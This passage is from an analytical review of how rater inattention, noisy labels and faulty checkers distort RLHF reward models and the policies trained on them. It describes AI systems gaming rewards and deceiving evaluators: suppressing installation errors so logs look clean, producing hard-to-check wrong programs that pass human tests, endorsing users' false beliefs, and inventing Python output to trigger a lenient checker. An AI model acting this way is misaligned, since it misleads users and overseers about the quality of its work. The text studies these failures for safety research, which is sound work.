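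Expertise is harder to separate from effort because an expert can often check in seconds what would take a novice an hour. A lack of either lowers β, but the remedies differ. If participants still misapply an emissions rule when they have plenty of time and a large bonus, the developer should train them or have someone else do the checking. Participants who catch the errors under those conditions already had the expertise and only needed more time or incentive.

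A fixed bias should persist even when checking is easy and well paid, and when experience shows that the cue is misleading. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels attributing a comment to a person, an AI system or both bias people's judgments of its logic more than they bias language models' judgments. A logical fallacy is in the text itself, so finding it takes thought but doesn't require looking anything up. Whether a comment contained a fallacy affected people's ratings of its logic much more than their confidence in their judgments. A developer who asks raters how sure they are may therefore learn little about which votes to trust.

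Bias and the effort of checking can also work together. A confident tone may create the first impression, and the effort of checking may determine whether the rater corrects it. An experiment could separate the two by presenting one false claim in a confident or a cautious tone and giving some raters a link to the passage that disproves it. If effort explains the missed errors, the link should greatly reduce the effect of tone. If tone changes the verdict just as much among raters who have read the passage, the bias doesn't depend on the effort of checking. Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Beck and colleagues varied the effort of checking while keeping the error the same. The experiment with the ages and the irrelevant words did, but its participants were not rating AI answers.

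### What preference datasets leave out

Most of these tests need a new experiment because the records from ordinary rating work contain too little about the raters. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), an outside researcher can usually see the prompt, the answers and the vote, and often a timestamp. The records sometimes omit rater identities and usually omit time on task, breaks, workload and what the rater saw earlier.

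They propose that stress and distressing material can change what raters prefer. In their model, each rater has a state s, and the reward that the rater assigns depends on it. The probability that A beats B in the data is then the average, over all states, of

σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s)).

Raters' psychological states add only random error when they make votes vary independently around a stable preference. But if most raters work under strain, and strain shifts their votes the same way, the error is systematic. For AI feedback this is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence for it. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, though some of them may also compare AI answers for the same contractors.

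Fatigue could have a similar effect through attention alone, if it raises the information cost and raters miss more hidden flaws late in a shift. Without a record of who rated what, and how far into a shift, a researcher couldn't separate fresh judgments from tired ones. Timestamps aren't enough, because longer texts take longer to read and some people are faster than others. For this reason, *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is, compares each annotator's times only with that annotator's other times. It also raises the possibility that consistently fast annotators give poorer votes. A method that takes speed as a sign of conviction would treat those votes as strong preferences.

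With fuller records, researchers could tell whether raters' attention or their taste had changed. If checking takes raters more effort, their votes should change mainly on pairs where something needs checking. If strain makes raters want warmer or more reassuring answers, their votes should also change on short supportive replies that contain no facts to check.

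## Which behaviors does training reinforce when raters do not check?

In the example with two qualities, raters gave too little weight to sound evidence, so the reward model scored answer A 0.6 higher than answer B, even though B was better. The raters preferred A 65% of the time, but the trained policy will write A far more often than that, because training amplifies differences in score.

### From a score gap to a policy

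Let τ be the constant that multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known formula for the best policy under this penalty, which gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score/τ).

At τ = 0.2, the gap of 0.6 multiplies the odds of A by e³, or about 20. A policy that starts out equally likely to write either answer ends up writing A 95% of the time, and its average deliberative reward falls from 2.5 to 2.05. If the reward model had learned the true gap, the odds would be 148 to 1 in favor of B.

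The outcome also depends on how often the policy writes A before training. If it does so once in a thousand answers, the same factor of 20 raises the rate to only about 2%. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues expect little change in a policy that already gives nearly the same answer every time.

Developers can also use the reward model without further training by drawing several answers from the policy and keeping the one with the highest score. If A and B are equally likely on each draw, the best of five is A 97% of the time. A gap of 0.006 between their scores would have the same effect as a gap of 0.6, because only their order matters.

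### Visible and hidden quality

Shapira and colleagues also derive a rule for any property of an answer, such as its length. When the penalty is strong, training changes the property's average by approximately its covariance with the score, divided by τ. A property can therefore become more common because it tends to occur in answers that score well for other reasons.

In the two-quality example, with visible quality v and hidden quality h, the deliberative reward is v + 2h and the learned score is v + 0.4h. If v and h are both normally distributed across the starting policy's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, the rule is exact. The table shows the changes in this case at τ = 1.

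| Correlation of v and h | Change in v | Change in h | Change in deliberative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.20 | +0.90 | +3.00 |
| 0 | +1.00 | +0.40 | +1.80 |
| −0.5 | +0.80 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| −0.8 | +0.68 | −0.40 | −0.12 |

If writing quality and evidence quality are uncorrelated, training on inattentive raters' judgments still improves both. The policy gets about 75% of the improvement that training on the correct score would produce at the same distance from the starting policy. If better-written answers tend to have weaker evidence, training can make the evidence worse even though raters give it some positive weight. At a correlation of −0.8, training makes the answers worse overall.

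The correlation could become negative because each answer has limited space. Suppose an answer has room for three paragraphs, each of which adds 1 to either v or h. An answer with one paragraph of clear explanation and two of evidence has a deliberative reward of 5 and a score of 1.8. Replacing the evidence with more explanation lowers the reward to 3 and raises the score to 3. Economists call this the multitask problem, after a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Their best-known example is a teacher who is paid for test results and neglects whatever the test doesn't measure. The problem doesn't arise if a policy can improve its writing without giving up evidence.

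### Flaws that cost nothing and polish that pays too much

Rationally inattentive raters can lead a reward model to overvalue a visible sign of quality, as the earlier polished-answer example shows. Polished answers were better than plain ones by only 0.7 on average, because one in ten had a hidden flaw. At λ = 1, the rater chose the polished answer in 98% of pairs. A reward model that can't distinguish sound polished answers from flawed ones would learn a gap of 4.0 from these choices. With Boltzmann raters at β = 1, it would learn a gap of about 0.7, which is correct.

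Suppose that half of the starting policy's answers are polished, and that 10% of the polished answers and none of the plain ones have the flaw, so 5% of all answers are flawed. With a gap of 4.0 and τ = 1, training makes 98% of the answers polished, so nearly 10% are flawed. The flaw itself adds nothing to the reward, and becomes more common only because polished answers do. The average answer still improves, since polished answers are better on average. The greater danger is that training also raises the share of polished answers that have the flaw, as in the example with three paragraphs.

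A policy can also gain by making its answers harder to check. The table shows the log odds that the same rater prefers each kind of polished answer to the plain one.

| Polished answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Flawed | −1.8 | 2.0 |

Doubling the information cost adds 0.8 for a sound answer and 3.8 for a flawed one. A policy may therefore score much better by writing a faulty program as one long block of tangled loops than as short, readable functions. But raters can easily see that such a program is hard to read and may mark it down for that, and those who learn that such programs often fail will become suspicious of them.

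### What random errors would do instead

A policy can also exploit a reward model whose raters make only random errors. When a kind of answer has received few votes, its score will be too high or too low by chance, and training favors the answers whose scores are too high. If a policy can choose among 1,000 equally good answers, and the chance errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 3.2. Errors a tenth as large reduce this to 0.32. Most exploitation should therefore involve unusual answers that raters have seldom compared.

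If rater errors are random, there is no reason to expect the overrated answers to be polished, obscure or badly sourced. A second reward model trained on new votes would overrate different answers, unless both models have the same tendencies. If the raters are inattentive, new votes from the same people should produce the same mistakes, even on common kinds of answers with many votes.

### When raters' experience is out of date

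A rater who doesn't check relies on past experience of how often answers are flawed, and training can change that rate. Suppose that a check takes 1 unit of effort and always finds the flaw, and that accepting a flawed answer is as bad for the rater as spending 5 units. Checking is worthwhile if 5 times the flaw rate is more than 1, so a sensible rater checks only when more than 20% of answers are flawed.

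If 5% of answers are flawed at first, the rater loses 0.25 per answer by not checking. Suppose flawed answers score higher because the policy has put its effort into what raters can see. Training can then raise the flaw rate to 20%, and the rater's loss to 1 per answer, without giving the rater a reason to check. Above 20%, a well-informed rater starts checking and marks flawed answers down. If the developer keeps collecting votes and updating the reward model, the flaw rate should stay near 20%.

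The rate of flawed answers can rise further if raters don't notice the change. At 60%, they would lose 3 per answer by not checking, but a rater who never learns which answers were flawed may still assume a rate of 5%. If the developer has frozen the reward model, even a rater who would notice can't help, because the policy trains on scores that reflect the old answers.

These figures also assume that the rater loses as much from a flaw as the developer does. If the developer loses 50 from a flaw, the developer would want raters to check whenever more than 2% of answers are flawed. A rater who loses only 0.5 on average, through a small chance of failing an audit, will never check.

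Showing raters what the current policy does may help keep their expectations up to date. Dandekar and colleagues had people compare clips of a self-driving car after watching a video of it driving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen the car drive well. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

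### Work that raters can't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who can't check part of the work, however hard they try. The rater sees a record of what an AI system did, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. The rater then compares two records by their expected value under that belief, with Boltzmann noise. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns how good the work looks to the rater.

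The policy that looks best to the rater may not be the best one. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same record, and neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, then the policy that looks best shows "deceptive inflation", "overjustification", or both. In deceptive inflation, it looks better than the best policy and the rater overestimates its work more. In overjustification, it performs worse than the best policy but the rater underestimates its work less.

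The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy but a lower true value, so the difference between its apparent and true value is larger. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that looks best must therefore have a larger average overestimate than the truly best policy, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

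In the paper's main example, an AI system installs software on a user's computer and can suppress the error messages. If the second of two packages is missing from the log, the rater can't tell whether the system skipped it or hid a failed installation. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −10 because the user must also find the problem, and skipping the package is worth 0. If the rater assigns probability p to a hidden failure when the package is missing from the log, they value that log at −10p, so hiding a failure looks better to them than reporting it whenever p is below one half.

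A rater who is too suspicious can cause the opposite problem. In another example, the log shows nothing by default after a successful installation, and the rater suspects that the system never tried. The system therefore learns to print a long report that the user would rather not have. In simulations of the two examples, the policy switched behavior at almost exactly the levels of trust the theory predicts.

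Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value are equal on average if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the policy behaves, a case they call unrealistic. The rater would also have to update that knowledge every time training changes the policy, so the outdated-prior problem applies here too.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a language model's wrong answers more convincing to people. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes for each question to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which take about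 15 minutes to read.

In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. For the reading task, a correct verdict earned $3 instead of $1.50, and for the programming task it earned up to $9 instead of as little as $1. The table shows how often people approved a wrong output before and after the model's training.

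| Task | Source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple tests of the program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval of the trained models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct. For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models to maximize correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

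The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs but found fewer errors. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after training. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The attention model predicts that evaluators would find fewer errors with the same effort if the outputs became harder to check.

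The programming task is the clearest example of flaws that training does not penalize. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63). Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. Limited checking best explains this result, because the reward was modeled on the checks that people were willing to make.

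The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's more readable program passed 58% of the full set and often failed the evaluators' first test. But the reward depended only on whether the program passed two tests, so a program earned nothing extra for being hard to read. The result shows that less readable programs mislead people, but not that training made programs less readable because that misled people.

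### Problems with the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. The reward models for the reading task were not given the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The policy received a story cut so short that 86% to 89% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, according to GPT-4o. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The policy could raise its score by arguing more convincingly, but had almost no way to raise it by finding the right answer.

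They then gave the reward model and the policy the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they again cut the policy's story short and withheld the story from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people.

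According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators also work with limited information. But even a hurried evaluator can look up one passage in the story. These reward models couldn't, so they were like a rater who never checks, whatever is at stake. The experiment does show that training a model to convince such reward models produces arguments that also convince people who have the story but only three minutes to use it. I think that reward-model error explains the trained behavior in the reading task better than inattention does, and that the evaluators' lack of time explains why they approved the results.

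The programming task had milder problems. The policy saw an incomplete problem description about a third of the time, and its programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect on the programming task.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues compare answers that endorse a user's false belief with answers that correct it. When the penalty is strong, training makes endorsement more common if endorsing answers have the higher average score. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model, this happens exactly when the log odds of choosing an endorsing answer over a correcting one are positive on average.

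Training doesn't always reinforce a behavior that wins most comparisons. Suppose endorsement gets 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% in the tenth, where the belief is absurd. The average log odds are then about −0.09, so training makes endorsement slightly less common. Inattention weakens this protection, because raters who haven't found out that a belief is false won't vote against endorsing it by 99 to 1.

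Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a policy more sycophantic on those prompts as the number of answers grew, and less sycophantic on the others.

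They suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may find it kinder or more supportive, which is a matter of taste, or may share the user's mistake, in which case checking could change the vote. A third possible reason is that, if users are usually right, a rater who doesn't check can reasonably take agreement as a sign that an answer is correct. This default would cause errors whenever the user is wrong, just as relying on polish does when a polished answer has a hidden flaw.

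Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness. Raters may like agreement, or they may use it as a cue when judging answers. A taste for agreement seems the better explanation when a user wants support for an opinion or a feeling, since there may be nothing to check. For factual questions, inattention is at least as plausible. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it scored answers with reward models, which may not have been able to identify the right answers.

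Shapira and colleagues also predict more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely to share the prompt's mistake. They didn't test this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that training could amplify the effects of raters' stress in the same way, if stress consistently changes which answers raters prefer.

### Confidence, format and length

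Inattention is the best explanation for why training reinforces a confident tone. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers and rated those answers higher. Training on these ratings would reward a policy for sounding confident. Some raters may also like a confident style, but that wouldn't explain why they missed more errors.

The two main explanations for raters' preferences about format are inattention and taste. Xing treats a preference for familiar formats as a default that a reward model learns as if it were quality. But headings and lists can also make an answer easier to use, and a rater who values them for that reason isn't making a mistake. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing raters the same flawed answer with and without headings, and telling half of them about the flaw. If headings matter much less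 to the raters who know about the flaw, the others were using headings as a substitute for checking. If headings matter just as much to both groups, raters probably like them for their own sake.

Long answers can appeal to inattentive raters because they look thorough and contain more claims to check. A suspicious rater may also reward an answer for showing all its work, as in the long installation report. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a policy trained on a reward model learned from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange produced longer but worse answers. That result alone doesn't show whether the voters had overlooked errors or preferred more detail.

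The most direct evidence on length suggests reward-model error. Wu trained reward models on preference data after randomly swapping some of the labels. The correlation between score and answer length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped. Swapping half of the labels leaves no information about what raters preferred, so the preference for longer answers in that case must have come from the network or its training. The original labels seem to have reduced it.

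## Is random error harmless, and is systematic error always exploited?

Votes from real people mix random errors, systematic errors and differences in taste, so researchers can't tell which of these shaped the behavior of a policy trained on those votes. They can separate the effects by starting with correct rewards and adding one kind of error at a time. In the experiments, training sometimes fails to average out random errors and sometimes fails to exploit systematic ones, although the definitions suggest it would do both.

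### Planting errors in an automatic checker

The cleanest experiments use tasks with a known answer. A program checks each output and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, so there are no raters and no reward model. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo model with 7 billion, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each step, the model answered each of 64 problems four times. Training then made an answer more probable if its reward was above the average for that problem.

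The random errors reversed a fixed share of the rewards for wrong answers, or for right ones, regardless of what the answer said. The systematic errors depended on something in the answer. For example, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The table shows how many new problems the models solved after training. Before training, they solved 21% and 16%.

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
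|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

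Random errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning. A policy can get around a systematic rejection by giving right answers in another form, in this case without the formatting mark. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every right answer written in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to repeat words in a way that confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic.

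Systematically accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong, nearly every answer earned a reward after about 50 steps. Training compares four answers to the same problem, so the policy learns nothing when all four earn the same reward, and progress stopped.

With "Certainly", the Qwen model put the word before its usual working, which was mostly correct, and training again reached a plateau. With "python", it wrote something like a Python program and then made up the output. In one example, it answered the sum above with −33.05, when the correct answer is 79.637. Training rewarded this behavior until the model could hardly solve any problems.

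### What makes an error exploitable

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as how much better or worse the answers containing it score, under the correct rewards, than the average answer to the same problem. They then trained the OLMo model about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The table shows four of these phrases.

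| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one ruined the model, which ended up repeating its instructions over and over. Answers containing "let me verify" were worse than average and fairly rare, so the phrase died out as the model learned from its correct answers. A rare phrase that tends to occur in correct answers can spread with them, as "add the first" did.

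A policy can't exploit a trigger that it never produces. A different Qwen model, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" and learned as well as it did with a correct checker. Some triggers are also hard to produce. When the checker accepted wrong answers only if their length was within a certain range, most runs were merely delayed.

To be exploited, the false reward must also be reliable. When "python" earned it half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct checker. At 80%, the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty checkers, attributes the result at 50% to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage uses only the correct rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the false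 reward is given.

A simpler explanation is that a correct answer always earns the reward, so a policy that solves more than half of the problems gains nothing from a trick that works half the time. This can't be the whole explanation, since both models started out solving only about a fifth of the problems. Presumably they were solving more than half before they had written "python" often enough to learn from it.

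A checker's initial error rate poorly predicts how much its errors harm training. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted close answers so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. It then made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward now pushed their estimates in one direction. The checker that accepted wrong answers containing "Python" also led to a collapse, although very few wrong answers contained the word at first.

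Occasional correct rewards helped more against a plateau than against a collapse. Using a correct checker at every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse took one at every second step. In most cases the policy still wrote the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct working.

### Systematic errors that do limited damage

Gupta and Joshi find that, across the studies they survey, how often the checker makes an error matters less than whether a policy can discover and repeat it. In one study, the checker was a language model that tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase such as "Thought Process:". After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of that phrase.

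Policies don't find every weakness, however. With another language model as the checker, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the checker approved. In a third study, researchers planted eight biases in a checker that scored answers against written criteria. Policies began to exploit six of them after between 68 and 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. The biases that had less to do with the task generally took longer to find. A systematic error can therefore go unexploited because training ends before the policy finds it.

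Other systematic errors depend on the question rather than the answer, so the policy can't produce more of them. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in a checker's answer key with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. In another study, incomplete tests let some faulty programs pass, which inflated the training reward. Accuracy on other tests didn't suffer, and the number of false passes didn't grow over 800 steps.

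Raters who all believe the same medical myth would make similar errors. A policy trained on their votes would learn to repeat the myth, but the policy can't make users ask about that topic more often. Raters who trust any answer with a confident tone are a bigger problem, because the policy can use that tone in every answer.

### When random error lowers the final result

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability a and rejects right answers at random with probability b. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

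J = 1 − a − b.

J is 1 when the checker makes no errors and 0.2 when it reverses 40% of rewards at random. As long as J is positive, right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, so a policy with enough training should reach the same result as it would without errors, but more slowly. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions went from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when trained without reversals.

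The penalty for moving away from the starting policy changes this, because it limits how far training can go. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(J/τ), where τ is the penalty coefficient. If τ is 0.2 and the policy is right 20% of the time at first, it ends up right 97% of the time without errors, but only 40% of the time with 40% of the rewards reversed, however long training lasts. Dividing τ by five would restore the original result, and a developer could likewise make up for raters who attend less closely to everything. But a developer who doesn't know the error rate doesn't know how much to change τ.

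In one study with a fixed training length and such a penalty, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The training also omitted a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the errors probably didn't cause the whole loss.

J doesn't fully explain the effect of errors, even random ones. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. The type of error also matters at the same J. In a programming task with J at 0.3, a model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

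The oddest exception is a Qwen model whose score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21 points after training on completely random rewards, compared with 29 points after training on correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete more than half of the problems when given only their opening part. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so their evidence that noise is harmless may not apply as well to other models.

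### Flipping votes in human preference data

Training a reward model can average out labeling errors or make them worse. Wu took about 160,000 human comparisons and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of them before training two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving with 16% of the labels swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

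The Bradley-Terry formula accounts for this contrast. If 30% of votes are flipped at random, a true score gap of 1 appears as 0.37, and a gap of 3 appears as 0.76. The better answer still scores higher, so accuracy hardly changes, but the smaller gaps mean that a policy trained under a fixed penalty improves less.

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, on either the clearest pairs, where the scores differed most, or the least clear. The table shows how often the smaller reward model then ranked two answers differently from the model trained on the original labels. A model whose rankings were unrelated to the original model's would differ on about 50% of pairs.

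| Swapped labels | Pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| 30%, at random | 20% |
| 30%, on the clearest pairs | 23% |
| 30%, on the least clear pairs | 40% |
| 50%, at random | 44% |

The same overall error rate can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which pairs the errors affect. Swaps on the least clear pairs nearly destroyed the signal for both reward models, while swaps on the clearest pairs left most of it intact. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn mostly from close calls.

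The direction of the result is surprising, though, because a simple Bradley-Terry fit gives the opposite. Suppose answers differ in only one quality, and the gap is 3 in 30% of pairs, 1 in 40% and 0.2 in the other 30%. Swapping every label on the closest pairs would shrink the learned scores by about 3%, while doing the same to the clearest pairs would reverse the learned ranking. Real answers differ in many ways, so a neural reward model may not behave like this example, but Wu doesn't explain how the score differences that define a clear pair were calculated. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

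Neither treatment closely imitates inattention. A small difference in score can mean that two answers are nearly equal, or that the original raters missed a large difference. Bradley-Terry raters make more mistakes on close pairs but never get more than half of those pairs wrong, whereas Wu reversed every label on the chosen pairs. An inattentive rater would make mistakes on pairs where one answer has a hidden flaw, and Wu had no way to identify those pairs.

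It is also unclear how much the swaps increased the reward model's preference for longer answers. The correlation of 0.39 between score and length with half of the labels swapped is a rank correlation, so it can't be compared directly with the ordinary correlation of 0.16 for the original labels. The ordinary correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, then fell to 0.15 with half swapped.

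Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When scored by the reward model trained on the original labels, the half-swapped model's picks were no better than random ones. The half-swapped model's own scores still rose with every increase in the number of answers, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

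### Over-optimization without rater error

A policy can exploit a reward model even when the labels contain no mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large fixed reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimized policies against the smaller models. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

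For policies that pick the best of several answers, the change in the true score closely followed

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and those trained on more comparisons generally gave better results.

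Gao and colleagues show that independent noise in the scores can't make the average true reward fall when answers are chosen by score. Suppose a score is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean then have a true reward 1 point above it on average. The improvement in true reward is smaller than the improvement in score, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. This reasoning fails if some kinds of answer have noisier scores than others. If rarely compared answers are both noisier and worse, choosing the highest scores will favor them, and the average true reward can fall.

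They think the fall happened mainly because the policy produced unfamiliar answers. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a similar setup. It counted an answer as unfamiliar if it contained a word, or part of a word, that would not have come next in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the true ranking on 76% of comparisons with familiar answers and 58% with unfamiliar ones. The share of unfamiliar answers grew as training went on.

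*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how much random errors add to the problem. It proves that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, no method can improve the average reward by more than

s·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted Kullback-Leibler divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound is the same whether the labels are perfect or contain Bradley-Terry noise. Noise lowers the gain that the paper can guarantee by a constant factor, but the gain still grows with M at the same slow rate. At p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit in the bound by only 37%.

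These results fit the view that random errors mainly increase the amount of data a developer needs. But the experiments again used a reward model in place of people, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They also tested only noise that follows the Bradley-Terry formula, not errors that raters share.

Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out a second source of over-optimization, the difference between what labelers choose and what they want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

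### From checkers to raters

The asymmetry between rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones probably carries over to human raters. An inattentive rater typically errs by accepting a bad answer, such as a polished one with a hidden flaw. Hand-written reward functions also seem to fail mostly by giving too much reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, say that most of the examples in a published collection of such failures involve overly generous rewards.

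The two properties that mattered for triggers, how common they are and whether they go with good answers, also apply to polish and a confident tone. Policies already write many polished answers, and these are better than average, so the experiments with checkers suggest a plateau rather than a collapse. The outcome could be worse if the policy has to give up sound evidence to add polish, as in the example with three paragraphs.

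The result for triggers that work only half the time does not carry over so easily to reward models, because a mistake that raters make only some of the time can produce a false reward every time. A checker that accepts a flawed answer half the time gives it half the reward on average, but a reward model always gives it the same score, which depends on how the raters' votes split. If raters miss 88% of the flaws in polished answers, a flawed polished answer always scores higher than a plain one. If they miss only 14%, it always scores lower.

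A reward model can also preserve an incentive to answer correctly that a checker with a trigger removes. A checker can give no more than 1, so once every answer contains the trigger "Certainly", a correct answer earns nothing extra. In the polished-answer example at λ = 1, raters catch some flaws, so a reward model that can distinguish a sound polished answer from a flawed one scores the sound one 3 higher. The policy still gains by avoiding the flaw, and it loses that incentive only when raters stop checking altogether.

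The planted errors also stayed the same throughout training, whereas raters may become suspicious of a flaw they keep seeing. None of these experiments varied how much effort it took to find a flaw. Egashira and colleagues chose words that a program could recognize instantly, and Wu swapped labels regardless of the answers' content. The experiments show how errors in the rewards affect training, but not which errors inattentive raters would introduce.

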